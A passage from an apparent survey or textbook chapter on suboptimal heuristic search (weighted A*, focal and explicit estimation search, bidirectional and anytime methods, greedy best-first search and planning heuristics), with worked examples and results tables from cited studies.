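The inconsistency after the first edge is 6, so the bound is 25. Adding a bypass from n₀ to n₂ at slightly under 5 and another from n₃ to n₆ at slightly under 11 brings the solution cost close to this bound. Suppose the bypasses cost 4.9 and 10.9. After expanding n₀, the search has n₁ with priority 16 and n₂ with priority 15.9, so it expands n₂ first, by the worse route. It finds the better route to n₂ when it expands n₁, but ignores it. Expanding n₃ puts n₄ on the list at 24.9 and the goal at 24.8, so the search returns a solution that costs 24.8. As the bypass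 costs approach 5 and 11, the solution cost approaches 25.

If the search does re-expand n₂, every later g falls by 1.9. The goal is then at 22.9 and n₄ at 23, so the search returns 22.9. Of the total loss of nearly 6, nearly 4 comes from the overestimate at n₄ and the rest from keeping the worse route to n₂. This agrees with the additive bound, which allows a loss of 4 here and which Futuhi and Sturtevant (2025) also prove in *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\**. (A program can also store the better route to n₂ without expanding n₂ again, and would then return a path of cost 22.9. Valenzano and colleagues add a direct edge from start to goal to defeat this.)

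Without re-expansion, search can return much worse solutions even when the heuristic is admissible. If every edge costs at least c, the bound is (C*/c − 1) · C*, which is quadratic in C*. Valenzano and colleagues construct graphs that come within a constant factor of this bound. In these graphs, the cheapest path has edges of cost 1, and the estimates alternate between exact and zero. When C* is even, the search returns a solution of cost close to C*(C* + 2)/4. For C* = 100, that is about 2,550, whereas A* with re-expansion would return a solution of cost 100.

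A search that doesn't re-expand states does much better on Martelli's graphs. It expands each state at most once, and its solution is within a factor of 1.5 of the optimum.

### The bound and the grid maps

Valenzano and colleagues also measured both policies on 35,360 pathfinding problems, using ten 512 × 512 grids with random obstacles covering 40% of the area. They ran weighted A* with octile distance, a consistent heuristic that can drop by more than the cost of a step once it is multiplied by the weight. Unweighted A* averaged 36,003 expansions per problem, and the table gives expansions relative to that figure.

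| Weight | Without re-expansion | With re-expansion | Share that are re-expansions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 1.5 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.52 | 65% |
| 5 | 0.33 | 3.17 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.30 | 3.28 | 91% |

At weight 10, the search with re-expansion takes more than three times as long as plain A*, although weighting is meant to make search faster. Its solutions average 12% above optimal. Without re-expansion, solutions average 18% above optimal, but the search does only about one eleventh of the work. The bound, computed from the inconsistency along the optimal paths that A* found, allows 475% above optimal.

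The search would lose that much only on a very particular graph, where each inconsistent stretch of the optimal path has a bypass in exactly the right place, at almost the highest cost the search will accept. On a grid, most detours cost only a little more than the stretch they replace. The bound depends only on the estimates and costs along one path, not on which bypasses exist, so it predicts the loss on an ordinary graph poorly even though it is exact for the worst one. The 18%, however, is an average over one kind of map and doesn't guarantee a similar loss on the next problem.

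Grids also make re-expansion look unusually bad. In *Revisiting Suboptimal Search*, Chen, Sturtevant and colleagues (2019) found it "catastrophically bad" on game maps, where many short loops of slightly different cost lead to the same square. It made little difference in most of their other domains. They also constructed a graph in which re-expansion saves an arbitrarily large amount of work, but they never saw such savings in their tests.

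Re-expansion does not always improve the solution. *Repair Policies for Not Reopening Nodes in Different Search Settings* (Sepetnitsky, Felner and Stern, 2016) gives a graph whose cheapest solution costs 11. With a weight of 4 and re-expansion, the search finds a solution of cost 22 and stops. Without re-expansion, the best solution on the list costs 24, so the search first expands a state on the cheapest path and finds the solution of cost 11.

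Skipping re-expansion is riskier when the heuristic is already inconsistent before weighting. Sepetnitsky and colleagues tested such a heuristic on a game map. When they required solutions within 1% of optimal, the search without re-expansion missed that target on 68% of the problems, but at a tolerance of 50% it never missed. To fix this, they store the states that the search skipped re-expanding. If the search can't prove that its solution is within the tolerance, it puts those states back on the open list and continues. At the 1% tolerance, this method averaged 7,410 expansions, compared with 8,154 for a search that always re-expands. At a tolerance of 100%, the averages were 3,398 and 6,619.

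## Overestimating on purpose to find a solution sooner

Much of A*'s work goes into proving that its solution is optimal, because it can't stop while any open state scores below C*. Ruml's lecture slides *Suboptimal Heuristic Search* describe the heuristic's job in A* as "more about procrastination or pruning than guidance".

An extreme case shows how much work it can take to prove that a solution is optimal. Suppose every state in a tree has b successors, every edge costs 1 and every state at depth d is a goal, so every path from the root to depth d is an optimal solution. If the heuristic is 99% of the true remaining cost everywhere, a state at depth k scores k + 0.99(d − k). This is less than d at every level above the goals, so A* expands all of those levels before it returns a solution. Multiplying the estimates by 1.02 makes them about 1% too high. The score then falls slightly with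 each step down, and the search reaches a goal after d expansions. The solution is still optimal.

### How accuracy limits the work

Dinh, Dinh and colleagues (2012), in *The Time Complexity of A\*, with Approximate Heuristics on Multiple-Solution Search Spaces*, work out how fast A* is when its estimates are nearly right but may err either way. They assume a tree with b successors per state, edges of cost 1 and the nearest goal at depth d. The heuristic satisfies

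(1 − ε₁) h*(n) ≤ h(n) ≤ (1 + ε₂) h*(n).

A* then returns a solution of cost at most (1 + ε₂)d and expands at most

2b^{(ε₁+ε₂)d} + dN

states, where N is the number of solutions at depths below (1 + ε₁ + ε₂)d. With three successors per state, a goal at depth 20 and a total error of 20%, the first term is 2 × 3⁴ = 162. The bottom level alone has about 3.5 billion states.

The bound follows from how A* treats states that lead to none of those N solutions. Such a state at depth k has a true remaining cost of at least (1 + ε₁ + ε₂)d − k. Even if the heuristic underestimates this cost by the full ε₁, the state's score exceeds (1 + ε₂)d once k is greater than (ε₁ + ε₂)d, and A* never expands a state with a score that high. Beyond that depth, A* therefore expands only states that lead to a near-optimal solution. The first term of the bound counts all states down to that depth, and the second counts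 the paths to the N solutions.

When near-optimal solutions are plentiful, as in the tree where every state at depth d is a goal, N is huge and the bound is not very informative. Dinh and colleagues prove that for any ε₁ above zero, however small, there is a set of goals and an admissible heuristic for which A* expands at least b^{d−1} states.

Underestimates only slow the search here, while overestimates can both slow it and worsen the solution. The bound doesn't explain why deliberate overestimation helps. If an admissible heuristic is always within 20% of the true value, multiplying it by 1.2 puts it between 0.96 and 1.2 times the true value, so the total error grows from 20% to 24% and the bound gets worse. The bound covers the worst case, in which the heuristic is too high near goals and too low far from them. Raising the estimates helps when the errors are more even than that, or when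 there are many acceptable solutions.

### Weighted A*

In 1970 Pohl proposed the simplest way to overestimate on purpose, which is to multiply an admissible heuristic by a constant w of at least 1. Weighted A* orders the open list by

f′(n) = g(n) + w·h(n).

The solution costs at most w·C*. Thayer and Ruml (2008), in *Faster Than Weighted A\**, prove this with a small change to the proof for A*. As before, take an open state p on a cheapest path with its correct g. Then

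f′(p) = g(p) + w·h(p) ≤ w·(g(p) + h(p)) ≤ w·C*.

The solution's cost is at most f′(p), for the same reason as in A*. If h is also consistent, the limit holds even when the search never expands a state twice, as in the grid experiment above.

On the Romanian map, with straight-line distances as h, a small change in w is enough to change the route.

| w | Limit, w·C* | Towns expanded, in order | Route returned |
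| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 418 km | Arad, Sibiu, Rimnicu Vilcea, Fagaras, Pitesti | 418 km |
| 1.1 | 460 km | Arad, Sibiu, Rimnicu Vilcea, Pitesti | 418 km |
| 1.15 | 481 km | Arad, Sibiu, Fagaras, Rimnicu Vilcea, Pitesti | 418 km |
| 1.2 | 502 km | Arad, Sibiu, Fagaras | 450 km |

At w = 1.2, Fagaras scores 239 + 1.2 × 176 = 450.2 and Rimnicu Vilcea scores 220 + 1.2 × 193 = 451.6. The search expands Fagaras first and finds a 450 km route to Bucharest. Because 450 is 1.6 below Rimnicu Vilcea's score, the search stops before exploring the better route through Rimnicu Vilcea. Raising the weight doesn't always reduce the work either, since the search expands one more node at w = 1.15 than at w = 1.1.

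The 450 km route is well inside the limit of 502 km, as is typical. In the proof, g(p) + w·h(p) equals w·(g(p) + h(p)) only if g(p) is zero, which normally means that p is the start. Once the search has moved along the optimal path, the additive bound gives a tighter limit of C* + (w − 1)·h*(p). With w = 2 and p halfway along the path, the limit is 1.5·C* instead of 2·C*.

In *Bidirectional Bounded-Suboptimal Heuristic Search with Consistent Heuristics*, Shperberg, Morad and colleagues (2025) report that A* averaged 16 million expansions on the 100 standard instances of the 15-puzzle with Manhattan distance. Weighted A* needed 3 million with a weight of 1.2, 320,000 with 1.5, 41,000 with 2 and 4,000 with 10. Even with a weight of 10, none of the algorithms they tested averaged more than 2.3 times the optimal cost in any domain. The speed-up depends heavily on the problem, though. In mazes,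 a weight of 10 only reduced the average from 99,000 expansions to 56,000.

### When a larger weight slows the search

The proof does not show that weighted A* will be faster than A*. In *When does Weighted A\* Fail?*, Wilt and Ruml (2012) compared A*, weighted A* with weights from 1.1 to 20, and greedy search, which is the limit as w grows. In six problem types, including the Towers of Hanoi, grid maps and a 3 × 4 sliding-tile puzzle, the search expanded fewer states as the weight increased. In four others, a small weight helped but a large one made the search slower again. In two of those four, greedy search expanded more states than A*.

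One of the four is a variant of the tile puzzle in which moving tile n costs 1/n. Another is a road network that Wilt and Ruml designed, with 150 cities spread over a 100 × 100 square and 150 places inside each city. Each city fits into a 1 × 1 square, so straight-line distance helps a lot in choosing which city to head for but very little in finding a way through one, which can take many steps.

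The size of the heuristic's error doesn't explain the difference, because greedy search depends only on the order of the estimates. Wilt and Ruml found that the correlation between h and the number of steps to the nearest goal is a better predictor. The table shows some of their results. For the road network, the number of links per city and per place is in brackets. The turnstile puzzle is a ring of 12 disks in which each move turns over three or four neighbouring disks.

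| Problem | Average error of h | Correlation with remaining cost | Correlation with remaining steps | Effect of a large weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Towers of Hanoi | 29% | 0.97 | 0.97 | faster |
| Tile puzzle, equal costs | 33% | 0.71 | 0.71 | faster |
| Turnstile puzzle, three disks | 21% | 0.59 | 0.59 | faster |
| Turnstile puzzle, four disks | 20% | 0.28 | 0.28 | slower |
| Tile puzzle, costs of 1/n | 29% | 0.67 | 0.37 | slower |
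| Road network (4) | 37% | 0.71 | 0.09 | slower |
| Road network (5) | 31% | 0.95 | 0.09 | about level |

The last row is the exception, because its heuristic barely correlates with the number of steps but orders states by cost so well that a large weight does no harm. Wilt and Ruml conclude that greedy search is fast if the heuristic tracks the number of steps or is extremely accurate about cost. This rule is based on eleven problem types, several of them variants of one another, so it is uncertain how strong the correlation must be. A more reliable conclusion is that a larger weight may not be faster when edge costs vary a lot, so it is worth testing several.

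### One estimate to guide, another to certify

Weighted A* uses the same number to choose the next state and to guarantee the quality of the solution, and it often expands more states than the guarantee requires. Suppose w = 2 and the search is about to return a solution of cost 120. A state with g = 50 and h = 30 has a weighted score of 110, so weighted A* expands it first. The guarantee doesn't require this expansion, because any solution through that state costs at least 80, and 120 is already within twice that.

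If h is admissible and the search reopens states when it finds better routes to them, the lowest ordinary score on the open list, f_min, is a lower bound on C* regardless of the order in which the search expands states. On the Romanian map with w = 1.2, the search stopped with Rimnicu Vilcea on the open list at f = 413. The 450 km route is therefore at most 450/413, or about 1.09, times as long as the best one, a tighter bound than the guaranteed 1.2. A program can choose states to expand using any estimate, admissible or not, and return a solution as soon as its cost is at most w·f_min.

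Thayer and Ruml's optimistic search first runs weighted A* with a higher weight than the user requested. Their tests used 2(w − 1) + 1, so a requested weight of 1.5 became 2. It then expands the states with the lowest f until f_min is high enough to prove that the solution is within a factor of w of optimal. On temporal planning problems with tight bounds, this often halved the search time. But in one planning domain where weighted A* slowed down at high weights, optimistic search slowed down at lower requested weights, because it runs with a higher weight than requested.

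Focal search, which Pearl and Kim introduced in 1982, keeps the two roles apart at every expansion.

1. Find f_min, the lowest f on the open list.
2. Form the focal list, which contains every open state with f(n) ≤ w·f_min.
3. From the focal list, choose the state that a second estimate rates best. Usually this is the state that appears to be the fewest steps from a goal.
4. If that state is a goal, return its path. Otherwise, expand it and go back to step 1.

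A returned goal costs no more than w·f_min, and so no more than w·C*, whatever the second estimate is. In practice, however, the orderings of the two lists often conflict. With an admissible heuristic, f tends to rise along a path as the number of remaining steps falls, so the state nearest a goal is often the one closest to the limit w·f_min. Its successors then fall outside the focal list, and the search goes back to shallower states.

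### Explicit estimation search

*Finding Acceptable Solutions Faster Using Inadmissible Information* (Thayer and Ruml, 2010) traces this problem to using a lower bound to decide which states look promising. Its algorithm, explicit estimation search, also uses a realistic estimate of the remaining cost, ĥ, which may be too high, and a corrected estimate of the remaining steps. With f̂ = g + ĥ, it chooses each state as follows.

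1. Find the lowest f̂ on the open list. Among the states whose f̂ is within a factor w of it, take the one with the fewest estimated steps to a goal. If its f̂ is at most w·f_min, expand it.
2. Otherwise, take the state with the lowest f̂. If that value is at most w·f_min, expand it.
3. Otherwise, expand the state with the lowest f, which may raise f_min.

Suppose w = 1.5, f_min is 100 and the lowest f̂ is 120. States with f̂ up to 180 count as promising, but only those with f̂ up to 150 pass the test against f_min. If the state with the fewest steps left has an f̂ of 170, the search expands the state with an f̂ of 120 instead. If the lowest f̂ were 155, no state would pass, and the search would try to raise f_min. The guarantee requires only that ĥ is never below h, because then every state that passes has f ≤ f̂ ≤ w·f_min, and a goal's f is the cost of the solution.

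The search can build ĥ as it goes. With a perfect heuristic, the best successor of a state has the same f as the state, so any rise in f measures an error in h. The program averages these rises, multiplies the average by the number of steps it expects to remain, and adds the result to h. If f has risen by an average of 0.2 per expansion and a state seems to be 30 steps from a goal, ĥ is h + 6. Thayer, Dionne and Ruml (2011), in *Learning Inadmissible Heuristics During Search*, found that such corrections gave faster search and better solutions in four domains, without any training data.

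Thayer and Ruml compared the methods on six kinds of problem, including robot navigation, the travelling salesman problem and a vacuum-cleaning robot. The table gives computing time relative to explicit estimation search, averaged over all six. Skeptical search, a simpler related method, orders states by g + w·ĥ and certifies the solution afterwards.

| Method | w = 1.5 | w = 2 | w = 3 | w = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
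| Weighted A* | 4.1 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Optimistic search | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Skeptical search | 2.6 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 13.9 |
| Focal search | 50.4 | 28.5 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

Explicit estimation search was second fastest in three of the six domains and third fastest in the other three. Skeptical search was fastest in three but outside the top four in two. Explicit estimation search does best on average because each of the other methods does very badly in at least one domain. It is therefore a good choice for an unfamiliar problem, but not necessarily when someone can test the alternatives first.

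The algorithm is weaker on grids, where expanding a state takes so little time that maintaining three ordered lists is a significant overhead. Weighted A* also does well on grids because it can skip re-expanding states. In a version of the 15-puzzle where one move can slide several tiles, the learned ĥ was poor, and plain Manhattan distance, which is inadmissible there, worked better.

Separating the roles carelessly can eliminate the benefit. Capping each state's score at w·f is a simple way to make any inadmissible estimate safe. But if ĥ is far above h, the cap applies to most states, and they are sorted in the same order as in A*. In the same tests, this method took 8 times as long as explicit estimation search at w = 1.5 and 86 times as long at w = 5.

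### Raising the lower bound

Every solution costs at least C*, so none can pass the test against w·f_min until f_min reaches C*/w. The search must therefore do some work to raise f_min, however good its guidance is. Explicit estimation search does this only when no more promising state passes its test. Fickert, Gu and Ruml (2022), in *New Results in Bounded-Suboptimal Search*, found that a simpler schedule works better. Their method keeps three queues, ordered by f, f̂ and estimated steps, and takes a state from each in turn. The second and third queues admit only states with f at most w·f_min. The method significantly outperformed earlier ones in a comparison covering standard search benchmarks and planning problems.

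Plain focal search has no rule for raising f_min and can make thousands of expansions without changing it. In *Probabilistic Focal Search*, Vu Duc, Le Huu and colleagues (2026) add a random rule. With probability p, the search expands the state that focal search would choose. Otherwise it expands the state with the lowest f, which can raise f_min. Both states are on the focal list, so the guarantee still holds. They tested seven bounds from 1.05 to 2, mainly with p = 0.7, and allowed 300 seconds per problem.

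| Problem | Solved by focal search | Solved by probabilistic version | Expansions relative to focal search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15-puzzle, three cost schemes | 44.3% | 83.6% | 0.39 |
| Travelling salesman, 40 cities | 78.6% | 99.4% | 0.06 |
| Travelling salesman, 50 cities | 58.3% | 96.4% | 0.13 |
| Pancake sorting | 70.2% | 72.0% | 0.87 |

The expansion figures count each failed run as the largest number of expansions seen for either method, so they partly reflect how many problems each method solved. This matters in pancake sorting, where each move flips the top part of a stack. On the stacks that both methods solved, the probabilistic version made 35% more expansions. In one run with w = 1.25, f_min was 98 throughout, so the focal list admitted anything up to 122.5. The solution, which cost 117, was eligible from the start. Focal search found it in 147 expansions, and the new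 method made the same 147 plus 30 that didn't help. Both methods also solved all the 50-city tours at w = 2, where the random choices nearly doubled the running time.

The gains are large where focal search gets stuck on a low f_min. But explicit estimation search and the rotating queues already spend effort on raising f_min. Vu Duc and colleagues did not compare their method with either, so it's unclear whether choosing at random is better than rotating.

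Someone who only wants a good answer quickly may not need a guarantee on its cost. In *Tunable Suboptimal Heuristic Search*, Wissow, Yu and Ruml (2024) tested a search that uses a single open list and guarantees no bound on solution cost. It orders states by g + h plus a multiple of the estimated number of steps, and it stops at the first goal it generates. It often beat both weighted A* and the rotating queues. Beam search, which keeps only a fixed number of states at each depth, offered an even better trade-off between time and solution cost, except in problems with dead ends, where it may discard every state that can still reach a goal.

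### Searching from both ends

Another way to raise the lower bound sooner is to search forwards from the start and backwards from the goal until the two searches meet. Shperberg and colleagues adapt a method of this kind that was already among the best for finding optimal solutions. When the forward search reaches a state n, it knows the cost g(n) of a path from the start. The backward search has a heuristic that estimates the same cost. The difference, e(n), shows how far the backward heuristic falls short at n. Each search orders its states by

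g(n) + w·h(n) + λ·e(n), with λ at most w.

The program stops when it has a solution that costs no more than the average of the lowest priorities in the two directions. With consistent heuristics, that average never exceeds w·C*.

A larger λ raises the lower bound faster but delays finding a solution. States far from where their search began tend to have larger values of e, so the extra term delays the expansion of the states closest to the other search. Shperberg and colleagues therefore expected large values of λ to suit weak heuristics and tight bounds, and their results matched this expectation. The table gives average expansions on the 15-puzzle. Setting λ = 0 amounts to running weighted A* from both ends.

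| w | Weighted A* | λ = 0 | λ = 1/w² | λ = w |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16 million | 19 million | 3 million | 3 million |
| 1.2 | 3 million | 658,000 | 449,000 | 950,000 |
| 1.5 | 320,000 | 78,000 | 143,000 | 688,000 |
| 10 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 | 575,000 |

Bidirectional search has a large advantage over weighted A* when the bound is tight, but the advantage is nearly gone by w = 10, where a badly chosen λ makes the search more than a hundred times slower. But on maps from a commercial game, weighted A* made the fewest expansions or tied for the fewest at almost every weight. It also made the fewest when sorting 18 pancakes with a very accurate heuristic. At w = 1.2, for example, it made 51 expansions, compared with 78 for λ = 1/w².

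### Anytime search

All of these methods need a value of w in advance, and it's hard to know which value will suit the time available. An anytime search returns a first solution quickly and keeps improving it until someone stops it. Anytime Repairing A*, which Likhachev, Gordon and Thrun introduced in 2004, starts with weighted A* at a high weight, reports the solution, lowers the weight and continues from the same open list. If it finds a better path to a state it has already expanded in the current round, it sets that state aside until the next round. Each round therefore expands a state at most once, reuses work from earlier rounds and still guarantees a limit on how much worse than optimal its solution can be.

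*A-MHA* (Natarajan, Saleem and colleagues, 2025) presents an anytime version of Multi-Heuristic A*, which can use several inadmissible heuristics at once. Each heuristic h_i has its own queue, ordered by g + w₁·h_i, and an additional anchor queue uses a consistent heuristic. The program expands a state from an inadmissible queue only if that queue's lowest score is at most w₂ times the anchor's lowest score. Otherwise, it expands the anchor's best state. The anchor's lowest score never exceeds w₁·C*, where C* is the optimal cost, so the solution costs at most w₁·w₂·C*. A heuristic that is useful in only one part of the problem can therefore help there without weakening the guarantee elsewhere. The anytime version lowers both weights after each solution.

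Natarajan and colleagues tested it on sliding-tile puzzles with 48 and 63 tiles, using inadmissible heuristics that were random mixtures of three standard ones. On the 63-tile puzzle, it solved 88% of instances within the time limit, compared with 71% for Anytime Repairing A*. It found its first solution in about half the time and guaranteed a final solution within a factor of 4 of optimal, instead of 5.2, but took a third longer to reach that solution. On the 48-tile puzzle, it solved every instance, compared with 75% for Anytime Repairing A*, but its first solutions took 16% longer. The extra heuristics helped less on the smaller puzzle, and maintaining several queues added overhead. In robot path planning, the inadmissible heuristics gave good early routes but delayed convergence to the optimal one. The exact percentages may be unreliable, because success rates such as 88.24% and 70.59%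 can't come from the 50 instances the paper mentions. The paper's copyright date is 2019, so the comparison leaves out more recent methods.

Vu Duc and colleagues also made an anytime version of their probabilistic search. It starts at w = 3 and, after each solution, sets w to 0.1 less than the ratio of that solution's cost to f_min. It stops once w is 1.05 or lower. They tried it on a variant of the travelling salesman problem in which the tour has to pass close enough to a required number of customers. It solved 189 of 234 medium-sized instances, while anytime focal search solved 82. Adding the same random choice to a search without a second estimate raised the number solved from 25 to 74. Vu Duc and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the second estimate, which guides their focal search by counting how many customers the tour still has to cover.

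## Search that follows the estimate alone

Greedy best-first search orders the open list by h alone. Weighted A* approaches it as the weight grows. Doran and Michie introduced greedy best-first search in 1966, and *GONDOR to the Rescue* (2026) describes it as the de facto state of the art for planners that need a solution quickly, regardless of its quality.

Greedy search can return a solution that costs arbitrarily more than the best one, even if the heuristic is admissible. Suppose the start leads to A and to B at a cost of 1 each. The goal is 2 away from A and 1,000 away from B, and the estimates are 2 at A and 1 at B. Greedy search expands B, puts the goal on the open list with an estimate of zero, and returns a path of cost 1,001. The best path costs 3, and A* would find it with the same estimates. Increasing the distance from B to the goal increases the loss by the same amount, without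 limit.

Typical losses are much smaller. Thayer and Ruml's *A Survey of Suboptimal Search Algorithms* compares greedy search with A* on grids where 35% of the squares are blocked. Greedy search generated far fewer states and returned somewhat longer paths. As with weighted A*, skipping re-expansion saved time but made the paths longer.

### Only the order counts

Since greedy search uses only the order of the estimates, even a huge error does no harm if it is uniform. Wilt and Ruml (2014), in *Speedy versus Greedy Search*, give the example of a heuristic that is 1,000 times the true remaining cost everywhere. Every state the search expands has a successor with a lower estimate than anything else on the open list, so the search never has to turn back. (The path may still be expensive. A direct edge from the start to the goal would win whatever it cost, because the goal's estimate is zero.)

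Conversely, a heuristic can be almost exact and still guide the search badly. Suppose a million states all lie 100 steps from the goal and are linked to one another, and the search starts among them. If each has an estimate of 99.4 and the states one step closer have estimates of 99.6, all these estimates are within 1% of the true distance. Yet greedy search expands all million states before any state closer to the goal.

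### Local minima and plateaus

In the maze below, a robot starts at S and has to reach G, moving one square at a time. Walls are marked #, and each number is the estimate for that square, its horizontal plus vertical distance from G. The estimate for S is 6.

```
8  7  6  5  4  3  2
7  #  #  #  #  2  1
S  5  4  3  #  1  G
```

Greedy search goes right from S, through 5, 4 and 3, and reaches a dead end. It then takes the only other open square, the 7 above S, continues to the 8 in the corner, and follows the top row to G. It expands 13 squares, three of them wasted. In a larger maze the dead end could contain thousands of squares, and the search would have to expand every one it could reach whose estimate was lower than that of the way out.

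Wilt and Ruml define a state as being in a local minimum if every path from it to a goal passes through a state with a higher estimate. The three dead-end squares are in a local minimum, as are S and the square above it, because the only way out goes through the corner. A plateau is a connected region where all the estimates are equal. If the estimate counted only the columns still to cross, S and the two squares above it would form a plateau with an estimate of 6. Good tie-breaking can sometimes get greedy search across a plateau quickly, but it can't help the search avoid a local minimum.

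Every route from a state to a goal has a highest estimate, and the state's high-water mark is the lowest of these. For S it is 8, because every route to G passes through the corner state, whose estimate is 8, and one route includes nothing higher. Wilt and Ruml prove that greedy search expands at least one state whose estimate equals the start's high-water mark and none whose estimate exceeds it. Overestimates therefore do harm when they put a high estimate on every good route, and underestimates do harm when they lead the search to states that can reach the goal only through states with high estimates.

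The lowest estimate so far is a poor measure of progress, because in the maze it falls to 3 in the dead end. In *Search Progress and Potentially Expanded States in Greedy Best-First Search*, Heusner, Keller and Helmert instead say that a search makes progress when it expands a state that has a successor with a lower high-water mark than its own. In the maze this first happens in the corner, where the mark drops from 8 to 7. From then on, the search never goes back to anything else that was on the open list, because it can reach a goal using only states with lower estimates. Each run is thus a series of separate searches, each from one such state to the next.

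### How much search they cost

One of these stages may contain craters, which are pockets of low estimates like the dead end in the maze. According to Heusner (2019), once greedy search enters a crater, it must expand every state there before leaving. Tie-breaking can still matter a great deal because it may determine which craters the search enters.

Heusner, Keller and Helmert, in *Best-Case and Worst-Case Behavior of Greedy Best-First Search*, measured how much tie-breaking affects the number of states expanded. They used the relaxed-plan heuristic described below on problems from the planning competitions of 1998 to 2014. The worst tie-breaking expanded about 10 times as many states as the best on problems without craters, and up to 100 times as many on problems with them. Taking the oldest state first, the newest first or a random one came close to the best case when there were no craters,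 but expanded about 10 times as many states as the best case when there were craters. No known rule for breaking ties seems to deal with craters well.

These figures come from the easier problems. Greedy search solved 2,519 problems in the collection, but only 764 were small enough for Heusner and colleagues to map the part of the graph the search might explore. Finding the best or worst case is NP-complete in general, even with the whole graph written out, because craters can overlap. If every move is reversible, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

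### Counting steps instead of cost

When edges differ in cost, estimating the number of steps left often guides greedy search better than estimating the cost left. Wilt and Ruml compared the two estimates on the same graphs, changing only the edge costs. When all edges have the same cost, the heuristic estimates steps. The turnstile puzzle is the ring of disks from the previous section.

| Problem and edge costs | Largest local minimum | Expected size | Expansions |
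| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tile puzzle, equal | 392 | 2 | 801 |
| Tile puzzle, 1/n for tile n | 51,532 | 87 | 93,010 |
| Towers of Hanoi, equal | 7,587 | 1,892 | 36,023 |
| Towers of Hanoi, small disks cost more | 35,874 | 4,416 | 559,250 |
| Towers of Hanoi, large disks cost more | 2,034 | 201 | 4,663 |
| Turnstile puzzle, equal | 296 | 250 | 933 |
| Turnstile puzzle, 1 or 10 per disk | 240 | 3 | 441 |

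On the tile puzzle, counting steps reduces the work by a factor of more than 100. On the Towers of Hanoi, it speeds up the search when small disks cost more to move, but makes the search nearly eight times slower when large disks cost more. In each case, the heuristic that makes the search faster has the smaller local minima.

When edges have low costs, a single error can create a large local minimum. Suppose the only way to the goal passes through a state with an estimate of 1, and the search finds another state whose estimate is mistakenly close to zero. If the estimate rises by no more than the cost of each edge, and edges below that state cost 0.05, it takes 20 steps to return to 1. In a tree with two successors per state, that is about a million states, and greedy search expands them all before the state that leads to the goal. If every edge counts as 1, the estimate recovers after one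 step. Wilt and Ruml also show, in a model where the heuristic takes random shortcuts through the graph, that a wider spread of costs makes such errors more likely. The model describes the average over all such heuristics, so there can be exceptions, such as the Towers of Hanoi when large disks cost more to move.

They also tested the rival explanation that the number of steps left predicts how much searching remains. On the tile puzzle, the correlation between the estimate at the start state and the number of expansions was only 0.14 with either kind of estimate, so that explanation doesn't work there.

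Ignoring costs doesn't always make the solution more expensive. On the tile puzzle with costs of 1/n, solutions found by counting steps cost 32.0 on average, compared with 27.0 for those found with the cost estimate. But on the Towers of Hanoi with expensive small disks, solutions found by counting steps cost 17,016, compared with 27,109 with the cost estimate.

### When a more accurate heuristic is worse

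For A*, an admissible heuristic that is higher everywhere is generally better because it is closer to the true value. Wilt and Ruml (2016), in *Effective Heuristics for Suboptimal Best-First Search*, show that such a heuristic can make greedy search much worse. They solved the Towers of Hanoi with 12 disks and four pegs, using a pattern database for the bottom eight disks, and then added a second database for the top four. The second database reduced A*'s expansions from 4.6 million to 2.2 million but increased greedy search's from 771 to 36,023.

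The database for the bottom disks creates no local minima. The top disks can always move out of the way without disturbing the others, so the estimate need not rise before the next useful move of a bottom disk. With the second database added, moving the top disks off their target peg raises the estimate, even when that is necessary to free a large disk. The search therefore tries many positions with the small disks in place before it moves them away.

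Similarly, on a 3 × 4 tile puzzle, greedy search needed 258 expansions with a database that tracks the tiles along two outer edges, and 11,583 with one that tracks the same number of tiles in a checkerboard pattern. A* needed 1.25 million and 1.42 million respectively, a proportionally much smaller difference. Once the outer tiles are in place, the search can solve the smaller puzzle that remains without disturbing them. With the checkerboard database, the estimate is zero when the tracked tiles are in place, but the others are probably in the wrong order, and the search has to move tiles it has already placed.

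The correlation between the estimate and the number of steps left, which helped to predict when a large weight slows weighted A*, also helps to predict these differences. Wilt and Ruml measure it here with Kendall's τ, which compares states in pairs and ignores the size of the estimates:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / (all pairs).

In their tests, greedy search did well when τ was above about 0.4 and badly when it was below. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.4 means the heuristic orders 70% of pairs correctly. A program can estimate τ before solving any problem. It searches backwards from the goal to find exact distances for nearby states, then compares those distances with the heuristic's values. On the tile puzzle, a program built a database by choosing which tiles to track so as to maximise τ. Greedy search needed 427 expansions with that database, compared with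 17,641 for the average database of the same size and 193,849 for the worst.

The threshold of 0.4 may differ for other problems, but τ takes little compute to calculate and applies equally to heuristics learned from data or written by a language model.

### Additive, max and relaxed-plan heuristics

Automated planners need a heuristic for problems that nobody has studied in advance. Most start from the relaxation in the first section, where actions never make facts false, and approximate the cost of its cheapest plan.

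The additive heuristic, which Bonet and Geffner (2001), in *Planning as heuristic search*, used in their planner HSP, treats every fact as a separate problem. A fact that is already true costs nothing. For any other fact p,

cost(p) = min over actions a that achieve p of [ cost of a + sum of cost(q) over the preconditions q of a ].

The estimate for the state is the sum of the costs of all the goals. The max heuristic replaces both sums with the largest single cost.

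Suppose two goals share a preparatory action that costs 4, and each then needs its own action that costs 1. The cheapest plan prepares once and costs 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. The additive heuristic counts the preparation twice and gives 5 + 5 = 10. The max heuristic takes the maximum of the two goal costs, which is 5. It is admissible because achieving all the goals costs at least as much as achieving the most expensive one.

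With ten such goals instead of two, the true cost is 14, the additive estimate is 50 and the max estimate is still 5. The additive heuristic is exact when the goals have nothing in common, which is where the max heuristic does worst. *New Admissible Heuristics for Domain-Independent Planning* illustrates this with stacking blocks, where each goal taken alone needs only one move, so the largest cost is the same however many blocks there are to stack.

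These errors affect greedy search only when they change the order in which it expands states. We can compare the state above with one where the preparatory action isn't available, but each goal has its own action costing 4.

| Estimate | Shared preparation | Separate actions | State the search prefers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True cost | 6 | 8 | shared |
| Additive | 10 | 8 | separate |
| Max | 5 | 4 | separate |
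| Relaxed plan | 6 | 8 | shared |

The additive and max heuristics both choose the wrong state, even though the max heuristic never overestimates.

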